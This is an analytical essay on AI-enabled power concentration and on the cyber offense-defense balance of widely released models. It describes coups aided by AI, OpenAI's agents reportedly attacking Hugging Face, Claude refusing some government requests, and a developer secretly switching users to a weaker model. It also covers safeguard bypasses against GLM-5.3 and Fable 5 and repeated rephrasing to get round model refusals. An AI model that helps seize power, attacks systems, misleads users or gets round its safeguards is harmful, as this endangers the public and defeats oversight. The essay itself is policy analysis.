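Many coups fail or produce governments that soon fall, so it matters whether AI would make a seizure of power last. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for the extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order must reinforce itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition excludes a monopoly that a court can break up and a dictatorship that is likely to collapse when the dictator dies.

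AI might differ most from earlier technologies on the last condition. Heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials who could turn against them, and company leaders have depended on boards and executives who could do the same. Populations have had leverage because states needed their labor and military service. Rivals have overtaken countries and companies that grew complacent. Leaders have died, and societies have changed their values. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these sources of change. For example, a ruler's AI systems could continue to enforce the same values after the ruler's death.

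*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that most people could lose their influence without a coup. In its account, powerful organizations invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. If AI did nearly all work, states and companies would get their money from AI instead. Parents would still want human teachers, but a government would have little financial reason to pay for schools.

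They compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government that can live on oil revenue has less need for an educated, productive population. But outcomes vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 from 1995 to 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea cut infant mortality only from 263 to 109.

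Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers decide how much welfare to provide based on the threats to their survival. By that reasoning, a ruler whose AI systems could put down any revolt would have less reason to look after people whose labor he no longer needed. The economic argument is therefore stronger if the argument about coups is also right.

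Norway lives partly on oil and still treats its citizens well. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is a reason to strengthen institutions before most of a country's income comes from AI. Their argument can also be tested against tax data. Company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and that share should rise sharply if AI replaces human labor. If people keep earning most of the income, the curse will be much weaker.

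Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, make institutions more democratic and build defenses against catastrophe. Like Buterin, they value defense partly because it removes an excuse for centralization. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, frightened voters might accept emergency powers that the government never gave back. Drago and Laine still accept some restriction, noting that limiting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states reduces the danger of concentrated power.

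They also distrust promises that centralization will be temporary. They cite the Soviet Union, where Lenin's followers expected the state to wither away, but Stalin used its power instead. A revolutionary dictatorship had far fewer checks than an American AI project would have, so the comparison shows only that a promise to give up power is unreliable when nobody can enforce it.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

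In 2026 the American government and its leading AI companies fought over who controls the most capable models. The longest dispute was between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department in January to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and it refused.

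The government went well beyond changing suppliers. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* recounts that President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on matters unrelated to defense. The department then formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. A federal judge later observed that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

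That judge, Rita Lin, ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it and had no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the department's internal memorandum had cited the company's dealings with the press as the reason to raise its risk level. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors. Lin still left the government free to choose another AI vendor.

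The department won a narrower case on September 25, when an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its own systems and those that contractors run for it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that Lin was applying a statute about sabotage by an adversary, while the appeals court applied one that covers any person able to deny or disrupt the operation of a technology. Anthropic could therefore count as a risk without having hostile intentions. According to the record, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and the majority accepted that commanders might not be able to rely on it for a lawful task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the statute's wording.

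Anthropic's refusal resembled an official's refusal to carry out an order. The government's response shows how severely it can punish a company for refusing, and Lin's ruling shows that a court can undo much of the punishment. But the refusal denied the department only one company's models, and a government that wants fewer limits can buy from a competitor willing to sell with fewer limits.

The dispute does not show that officials planned to spy on Americans illegally or to stage a coup. The department asked for lawful uses, and people who trust the law and the courts may think that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide what the military does. A company's veto might block policies that voters chose as well as abuses. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot, but it was also a disagreement over contract terms that two courts could hear, which is far from the irreversible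 order in their definition.

### The events of June 2026

In June, Anthropic and the White House each showed how quickly they could change what other people could do with AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes what happened. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. When a request touched on a dangerous subject, such as hacking or biology, the safeguards switched the user to an older, weaker model and told them so. They also switched models when they detected possible distillation, but without telling the user. AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and holding back open-source research. On June 11, the company apologized and began telling users about these switches too.

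This episode shows that a developer can give some people worse answers without telling them. The company alone decided which requests got the full model, and one of its reasons, preventing competitors from copying the model, was partly commercial. But substituting a weaker model is much less serious than training a model to work secretly for its owner. The quick reversal suggests that criticism can restrain a company once people know what it is doing, but criticism is little help against a practice that stays secret.

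On June 12, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The White House responded by placing Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so difficult to comply with that it withdrew both models, even from Americans. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that the administration accepted Fable 5 only after long negotiations in which Anthropic had to explain how its safeguards worked.

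The order shows that the American executive can make a company take a leading model off the market almost immediately, without new legislation. Because it came a few months after the military dispute, it led to suspicion that officials were disciplining Anthropic. The Stimson Center raises that possibility but does not establish it, and the reported weakness in the safeguards gave officials a security reason to act. Someone planning a coup would also need to direct a model themselves, not just stop other people from using it.

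Leicht sees these events as part of a gradual shift of control to the state. He says officials also stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. Under an executive order, the US National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models raise national security concerns, and the government would see those models before release. Officials could then delay a release just by taking longer to test the model. Leicht thinks most officials are reacting to real dangers one at a time rather than plotting, but that each new control tends to remain in some form after the emergency passes.

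He also explains why control of AI might last longer than past attempts to control information. The most capable AI depends on large data centers, expensive chips and companies that need the government's goodwill. A state could also use advanced AI to monitor chips and find anyone developing a rival system. This part of his argument is a forecast, and open-weight models are the most obvious exception to it.

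### Institutional counterweights

People who worry about concentration have proposed several safeguards against it. Each works better against some ways of gaining power than others, and the placements in the table are rough.

| Counterweight | Openly loyal AI | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing developers | Weak, because a ruler can choose the most obedient supplier | Some protection, because rivals can recognize a suspicious model | Strong against one company, weaker against a government |
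| Access for legislatures, courts and auditors | Some protection, because others can see how officials use AI | Strong if auditors can examine training | Strong if access includes the best models |
| Published rules on what models will obey | Strong if the rules also bind the ruler | Weak without audits | None |
| Limits on government use | Strong while courts can enforce them | None | Some protection against misuse by officials |
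| Open weights | None | Some protection, because outsiders can study the model | Partial, because running it takes computing power |

Competition protects people mainly from the leaders of a single AI company. If one company tried to use its models to gain power, the government and the public could turn to its competitors for help. Competition does less to restrain a government, which can play suppliers off against each other. It would also fail if one developer's lead grew so quickly that its rivals' models no longer mattered.

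Giving more institutions access to AI deals with that problem more directly. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent institutions, so that a legislature could scrutinize the president using AI as good as the president's. Davidson adds that if AI makes political crises unfold ten times faster, a one-day delay in parliament will matter as much as a ten-day delay would now. Centralizing power would speed up decisions but would be dangerous, so he would rather give democratic institutions AI that helps them analyze problems and negotiate.

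To look for hidden loyalty, auditors would have to question the finished model and also examine how the developer trained it and who could change its training data or weights. To detect exclusive access, they would need to know what the company's unreleased systems can do and how it uses its computing power. Weight security also matters, because a thief or disloyal employee with the weights could bypass every rule the company's leaders follow.

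Leicht would keep civilian agencies involved and build up evaluators outside both the government and the companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what had gone wrong. If outside evaluators do this better than the NSA, intelligence agencies will find it harder to claim that only they can supervise AI. He also recommends protection for whistleblowers and an investigative body with the power to demand evidence after an accident. All of this depends on outsiders' continued access, which a government can cut off by classifying the relevant information.

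Published rules matter most as AI replaces people who might have refused an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train models not to assist a coup, no matter who gives the instruction. In the earlier example, if a model does the work of 90 people and has a 90% chance of refusing an unconstitutional order, the chance that the model and the other ten people all cooperate falls from 60% to about 6%. But a thousand copies of the model protect little better than one, since they are all likely to respond the same way. A plotter could also reword the request and try again, and with 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. A refusal therefore protects people much better if it also alerts someone outside the plotter's control.

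The appeals court's decision shows how hard it may be to establish such rules through contracts. The department treated possible refusals of lawful tasks as a security risk, and the court let it exclude the model for that reason. A company whose model refuses a broad range of orders can lose military customers to one whose model does not. A law requiring every military AI system to reject clearly illegal orders would remove this disadvantage. Legislators would have to write it narrowly, because a model that refuses lawful orders in an emergency could also lead to deaths.

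Limits on government use of AI have the same advantage if a legislature sets them. Anthropic's contract terms bound the department only when it used Anthropic's models, while a statute against mass surveillance would apply whichever model the department used. Enforcing such a law still depends on someone discovering a violation and going to court. Anthropic knew about the government's measures and could afford to sue, but people under secret surveillance may never know they have a case.

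### Whether open weights disperse power

Open weights let people use a model without anyone's permission, which none of these institutions can offer. The developer cannot secretly switch people's copies to a weaker model, and a court, a newspaper or a foreign government could keep using its copy during a dispute with Washington.

Open weights also limit what closed developers can charge. Drago and Laine give the example of an AI system that can do a skilled job for about $20,000 a year. A company can profitably replace an employee at that price, but most individuals can't afford the system to compete with the company. A good open-weight alternative would push the price down.

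But people still need computers to run a free model, and releasing its weights does not change who controls the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of global AI computing capacity.

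Suppose that running one installation of a powerful model takes 64 chips, the recommended minimum for Kimi K3. A university with 640 chips could run ten installations, while a company with a million could run 15,625. Both would have the same model, but the company could assign over 1,500 times as many AI workers to a problem. Ten installations may be plenty for answering a legal question or checking a budget, but the number matters a great deal for searching every government network for flaws or monitoring a whole population.

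Renting computers narrows this gap but makes users dependent on cloud companies. Drago and Laine point out that large providers can run models cheaply partly because they combine requests from many users. A person who runs the same model at home loses that saving. Renting from a cloud company preserves it, but the company can cut off service, or a government can order it to. Open weights may therefore shift some power from the companies that train models to those that own data centers.

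Training is even more concentrated than use. People can adapt a model they have downloaded, but building its successor takes another large training run. If the developer stops releasing weights, users are left with a model that gradually falls behind. Drago and Laine acknowledge that richer organizations may always be able to afford something better. How much this matters depends on whether a small advantage in intelligence brings a small or an overwhelming practical advantage, and they know of no general argument that settles the question.

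Proposed technologies could spread computing power as well as models. They include methods for training one model on many separate computers and hardware that keeps a customer's work private even from the data center's owner. A publicly funded research commons would also help spread computing power. These measures address the concentration of computing power that open weights leave in place, but even together they would have to become very large to match the leading companies.

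### Arming the wrong people, or trusting the few

Wide access could also help people who want to seize power. A general planning a coup could use an open-weight model to identify loyal officers, plan the capture of television stations or break into the government's communications. Open weights also weaken another counterweight, published rules on which orders models will obey, because someone who can retrain a model can train it to break those rules.

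How serious this is depends partly on who is most likely to attempt a takeover. A president or the head of an AI company already has access to excellent models, so an open release adds little to what they can do and gives their opponents a better chance to resist. A rebel group or a junior officer gains much more. Wider access might therefore reduce the danger on balance in a stable democracy with a powerful executive, but increase it in a country with frequent coups. Nobody has measured either effect. Giving legislatures and auditors access is easier to justify, because it strengthens those who check a government without giving everyone the same tools.

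Another objection is that a few licensed companies may be easier to hold to account than thousands of independent developers. Regulators can find a few large companies, inspect their records and require changes that affect most users at once. Nobody could audit every person who has modified an open-weight model. Even the Stimson Center, which argues for resilience and openness, accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right.

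The objection is strongest when the regulator is independent of both the companies and the head of government. Without that independence, a small number of companies makes abuse easier, because an official who wants to control AI has only a few executives to persuade or threaten. Leicht thinks the government and the leading developers increasingly depend on each other, since the government needs their technology and they need its approval. The two may then have more reason to cooperate than to expose each other's misconduct.

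Many small AI developers can do harm that no regulator notices, but none of them is likely to be able to take over a state. A few large developers are easier to watch, but if regulators fail to watch them, the harm could be irreversible. Someone who mainly fears a homemade pandemic can therefore reasonably accept more concentration than someone who mainly fears a dictatorship. Both could support restricting the most dangerous capabilities while guaranteeing outside institutions the right to examine and use the same models.

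Leicht wants the US Congress to pass at least a modest law before a crisis, and he favors the FRONTIER Act, a bill that provides for independent evaluators. Waiting might produce a better bill, but he points out that legislatures acting in an emergency have often given more power to the executive, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

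## Cyberattacks: whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

When a company releases an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers and software owners can both search more than before. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that rising investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground invasion, for example, a small army leaves gaps in a long border that a larger one could cover. The paper derives this finding from simple mathematical models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. The models use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's chance of success for any combination of spending by the two sides.

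### A finite stock of flaws

For software, suppose that a program contains 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently and with equal effort, so each side has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. Defenders then fix a share r of the flaws they find. Attackers can use whatever they have found and defenders have not fixed:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defenders fix all they find | They fix half | They fix 7% |
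|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 84 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 92 |

If defenders fix everything they find, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls as searching increases, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result predicts. The peak comes at p = 1/(2r), which is above 100% when defenders fix less than half of what they find. In that case the number never peaks, and more searching always helps the attackers. The last column uses the share of flaws for which developers had released patches in the largest Glasswing count.

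The argument that wide access helps defenders depends mostly on how many of the flaws they find get fixed. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and a capable model raises a side's chance of finding each one from 10% to 90%. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers can use 9 flaws when both sides have the model and 81 when only attackers have it, so giving defenders access helps greatly. If defenders fix only 7% of the flaws they find, those numbers are 84 and 89, so giving defenders access makes little difference. Keeping the model from attackers would make a large difference, because they could use only about 9 flaws if only defenders had it.

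Two of the example's assumptions are doubtful. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so the stock of flaws may never run out. The two sides may also find the same flaws, since they can use the same models. In that case, defenders who fix flaws quickly leave attackers very few to exploit, and speed matters more than the amount of searching. The growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of findings suggests that separate searches overlap.

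### Skills and organization

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) objects to treating the balance as a property of technology. Slayton compares each side's costs in an operation with the operation's value to that side, and finds that the costs depend heavily on how well an organization manages complicated systems. A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief based on her article attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to their simpler goals and defenders' poor management.

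Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged machinery at Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little. Physical sabotage is usually harder than stealing data because the attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that run it.

AI could change the costs of both attack and defense. A model that supplies expertise helps both a small gang without experts and a town without security staff. But it does less for an organization that knows about its flaws and has never given anyone the authority to take a server offline and repair it. Slayton's analysis predates these models, and an attacker may soon be able to use one to learn how a particular pump or turbine works.

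Scholars disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *Deception and Detection*, published in *International Security*, argues that automation helps defenders more because a cyberattack requires creative deception. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed the literature and found no consensus, though scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors offense. It leaves that dispute open and examines whether AI will make matters better or worse than they are now, the more useful question for someone deciding whether to release a model.

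### The tests of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave those partners a very short head start. After the weights were released, researchers could study what happens when anyone can download a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

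*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on September 29, compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted to Glasswing partners. One test used flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit, meaning a working attack on a flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410.

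Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the test does not show that either model is better. Repeated attempts on the same flaw are not independent, which makes the comparison even less precise. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which probably explains why its figure is so much lower than the 54.4% that Z.AI reported for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the previous version's score as 24.4%, so by Z.AI's own measure the model's score more than doubled in about two months.

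Anthropic also tested how much the model helps a person. According to Kumari, its researchers used a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to produce an exploit from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. The researchers were skilled, so a novice might have needed much longer or failed. But the test suggests that a professional attacker can exploit a known flaw with minutes of labor instead of days.

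GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but add that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and chose the techniques, so its comparison of safeguards needs independent confirmation. Other testers have confirmed much of what Anthropic reports about capability.

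One of them is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems. It had found a similar lag for the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June, whose cyber capabilities it judged similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February (CAISI, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer lag from an index of several benchmarks.

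The lag also seems to vary with the task. The security research firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole operations, with many dependent steps across several machines. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, but the gap in results is large. So GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into an attack, but apparently well behind newer closed models at running an entire intrusion.

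Irregular's results also suggest that high benchmark scores on famous open-source programs may overstate the danger to private software. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when GLM-5.3 was tested on finding flaws in open-source programs, code it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Attackers can still use real flaws found this way, but memory does not help a model find flaws in code that a company has never published or wrote last week.

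### Epoch's study of the patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. During this gap, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw on machines that haven't been updated. Until recently, this took considerable time and expertise.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser. The study, which Epoch AI published on October 30, imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, each time producing a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer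 without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Computing for each successful attack cost about $1,000. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, which would deter most amateurs. A criminal group would pay for preparation once and then about $1,000 for each later version, and it could reuse or sell the result.

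Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer planned to release its weights in early November. Anthropic's cheap Chrome exploit began with two known flaws and a researcher's help, so it does not contradict Epoch's failure. Together, the two results suggest that expert guidance still helps against a well-defended program.

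The Firefox attacks did not test the patch gap alone, because the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. The fix should make future attacks of this kind harder. The study makes no claim about the overall balance between offense and defense.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the study refused a request or intervened, and neither did Z.AI. Epoch had described the work as a security exercise, but any attacker could make the same claim. Saxe expects capable attackers to avoid hosted models because they fear being monitored, but that fear depends on which company hosts the model.

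The patch gap changes the example of the 100 flaws, in which attackers and defenders each find half. On a computer whose owner never installs updates, attackers can use the 50 flaws they found themselves. If defenders publish a fix for every flaw they find, attackers can also learn about the 25 that only defenders had found, which raises the number of usable flaws on that computer to 75. A program such as Glasswing could therefore lower the risk for most Firefox users, who install the fixes, and raise it for a clinic with an old browser.

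Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, get them to users faster, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the model needed less than two days. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers usually work in public. It may also protect users less over time. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what changed in Windows updates, even though Microsoft does not publish the code. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do this.

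### Black October

People called October 2026 "Black October" after a series of critical flaws was disclosed late in the month, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in the number of reported vulnerabilities and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while it investigated a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

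These events are hard to interpret. A disclosure means somebody has found a flaw and told the public, often after the owner has prepared a fix. A surge of disclosures can come from successful defense, from attacks that forced companies to act, or from both. The Binance case is also weak evidence, as Nathan Lambert points out, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

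Counts of known exploitation are more informative than counts of flaws. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and counted two of them, about 0.5%, as exploited. Anthropic had found and reported these flaws, which gave defenders the best chance of fixing them first, so the rate may not apply to flaws that attackers found. The count also excludes undetected attacks. Intruders often stay in a network for weeks before they steal anything or demand money, so the effects of a model whose weights were released at the end of August might not appear until the winter.

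A few weeks before Black October, Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was GLM-5.3. By his account, it was as capable as Mythos, and its weights had been public for over a month with little sign that much had changed.

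He was arguing against predictions he considered exaggerated. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Anthropic itself had warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his forecast but was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant. He now expects the industry to go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works with software, and he gives more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. By that standard, the disruption so far has mostly affected organizations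 that run large digital services. He also points out that finding an exploit is only one step. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only if the attacker can get people to visit the page.

Lambert's forecast has held up better than the predictions of immediate disaster, but GLM-5.3 is a poor test of it. By the time its weights came out, Glasswing's partners had spent more than four months finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had lost Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have faced software that nobody had yet checked with such a model. A quiet September fits equally well with Lambert's view that the danger was always moderate and Anthropic's view that the head start prevented something worse. Even a much worse autumn would not have settled the argument, because nobody can tell from the outside which attackers are running GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

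### Evidence that AI helps defenders

The first large public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

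By those figures, writing a fix was already fast and cheap before any of the models in this dispute existed. But the organizers could check a repair against a flaw they had made themselves. The maintainer of a real program must also check that a fix doesn't break something else, perhaps on hardware they don't own. When Google DeepMind announced its repair system CodeMender in October 2025, the system had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and people had reviewed each one before submitting it. Those fixes are useful, but AI now reports thousands of flaws.

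Checking reports takes much of defenders' time. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper behind CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. AI agents in that paper produced 759 crashes that might have indicated new flaws, and people who examined them confirmed nine flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. Newer models probably do better, since 91% of the Glasswing findings that were checked proved real. Still, a conscientious maintainer has to look at every report, while an attacker can ignore the useless crashes and try the one that reveals a flaw.

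Defenders can also use open-weight models to find flaws. Z.AI and Chinese security teams used GLM-5.3 to search 269 open-source projects and, after expert review, reported 2,436 flaws, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). At launch, Z.AI had published 53 of the findings and was still notifying projects about most of the rest. Two weeks later, anyone could download the model and look for the same flaws. The counts are Z.AI's own and do not show how many projects had a fix ready when the model became available to download.

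The most direct evidence for open weights comes from the Hugging Face investigation of July 2026. After commercial models refused to help, the company's responders finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers.

The model that did the work was well behind the frontier. CAISI assessed it as about as capable at cyber tasks as a closed model from February, which was enough for this work. A less capable model that answers reliably can be more useful for reading through records of an attack if the better model doesn't answer. Running the model locally also meant that evidence of the break-in, which may include passwords and customers' data, did not have to go to another company.

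Gated access could have solved the problem of refusals. OpenAI already had a program with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and Anthropic's later program covers malware analysis. But a company has to enroll before it needs help, because its team cannot wait for approval during an intrusion. The incident therefore supports advance approval for every organization that might have to investigate an attack. It supports open weights mainly as a backup, for responders that no program has approved and for attacks caused by the AI company's own systems.

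GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. This lack of refusals worries Anthropic, but it helped the responders at Hugging Face.

### Which stage limits each side

An attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into an exploit, reach a victim, stay undetected while moving through the network, and then get money or do damage. AI has made the early stages much easier but has helped less with the later ones, at least with open-weight models. GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multistep scenarios, and even AISI's hardest simulated network had no security team to notice an intruder. If *Deception and Detection* is right about the importance of creative deception, defenders keep an advantage in these later stages.

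It is unclear how long that will last. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that agents running on private machines could help with many tasks at once. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that closed models can already handle long operations in simulation. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they would reach that level in the first half of 2027.

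Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix, test it, release it and get it installed. AI has made finding flaws far faster and can often write the fix. The delays come in testing, releasing and installing it, and they vary by type of organization.

Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to install updates. They have to check that scanners and patient records will still work, and they cannot switch off equipment that is keeping someone alive. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. A rule that hospitals must install every fix within two days would protect them from exploits but expose them to bad updates. Testing updates on spare systems and separating medical devices from office computers would help with both problems, and neither requires access to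 a frontier model.

Physical sabotage is difficult, as Slayton's study of Stuxnet illustrates, and this gives power and water companies some protection. But their control systems often run for decades, and operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update them. An attacker also may not need to reach those systems to disrupt service. When criminals locked the business computers of the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution.

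In volunteer-maintained software, the shortage comes earlier, when maintainers check reports and approve fixes. Funding this work does a lot of good because one repair can protect everyone who uses the program. Searching the same code again with a better model helps much less while results from the first search are still waiting for review.

Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly an organization can act on the vulnerabilities a model finds. It probably helps defenders more at organizations that write their own code, employ people to repair it and can update users automatically, as Mozilla and Google do. Attackers probably benefit more when their target depends on other people's fixes and takes weeks or months to install them. Slow organizations are much more common than fast ones. The large companies that argue for wide access in open letters are mostly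 fast, so their own experience may be a poor guide to how a release would affect a rural hospital.

Attackers already have GLM-5.3, so keeping equally capable closed models from ordinary defenders now does very little to protect against attacks on flaws within that model's capabilities. Restricting newer closed models can still delay attackers in long operations, which those models handle better than GLM-5.3, and the delay is most useful if people use it to install fixes.

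### The missing data

Two kinds of data would do the most to settle whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. One would compare, for each flaw, how long attackers take to produce an exploit with how long organizations take to install the fix. If both times are measured from when the developer publishes the fix, an organization is exposed for the difference between them. The figures in this table are invented, except for the weekly updates and the two days, which roughly match Epoch's Firefox tests.

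| Organization | Time to install a fix | Exposure if an exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if an exploit takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser user with weekly updates | 7 days | None | 5 days |
| Large company | 21 days | None | 19 days |
| Hospital | 60 days | 30 days | 58 days |

Faster exploits expose organizations that used to be safe and nearly double the hospital's exposure. The table also shows why an average over all computers would mislead, since most machines might get fixes within a week while the ones that matter most for public safety take two months. Researchers would need the whole distribution of fix times before and after a release such as GLM-5.3's, separately for browsers, servers, medical devices and industrial equipment. The time to a first known attack is easier to measure than the time to a first exploit, but the measured time will be too long whenever early attacks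 go unnoticed.

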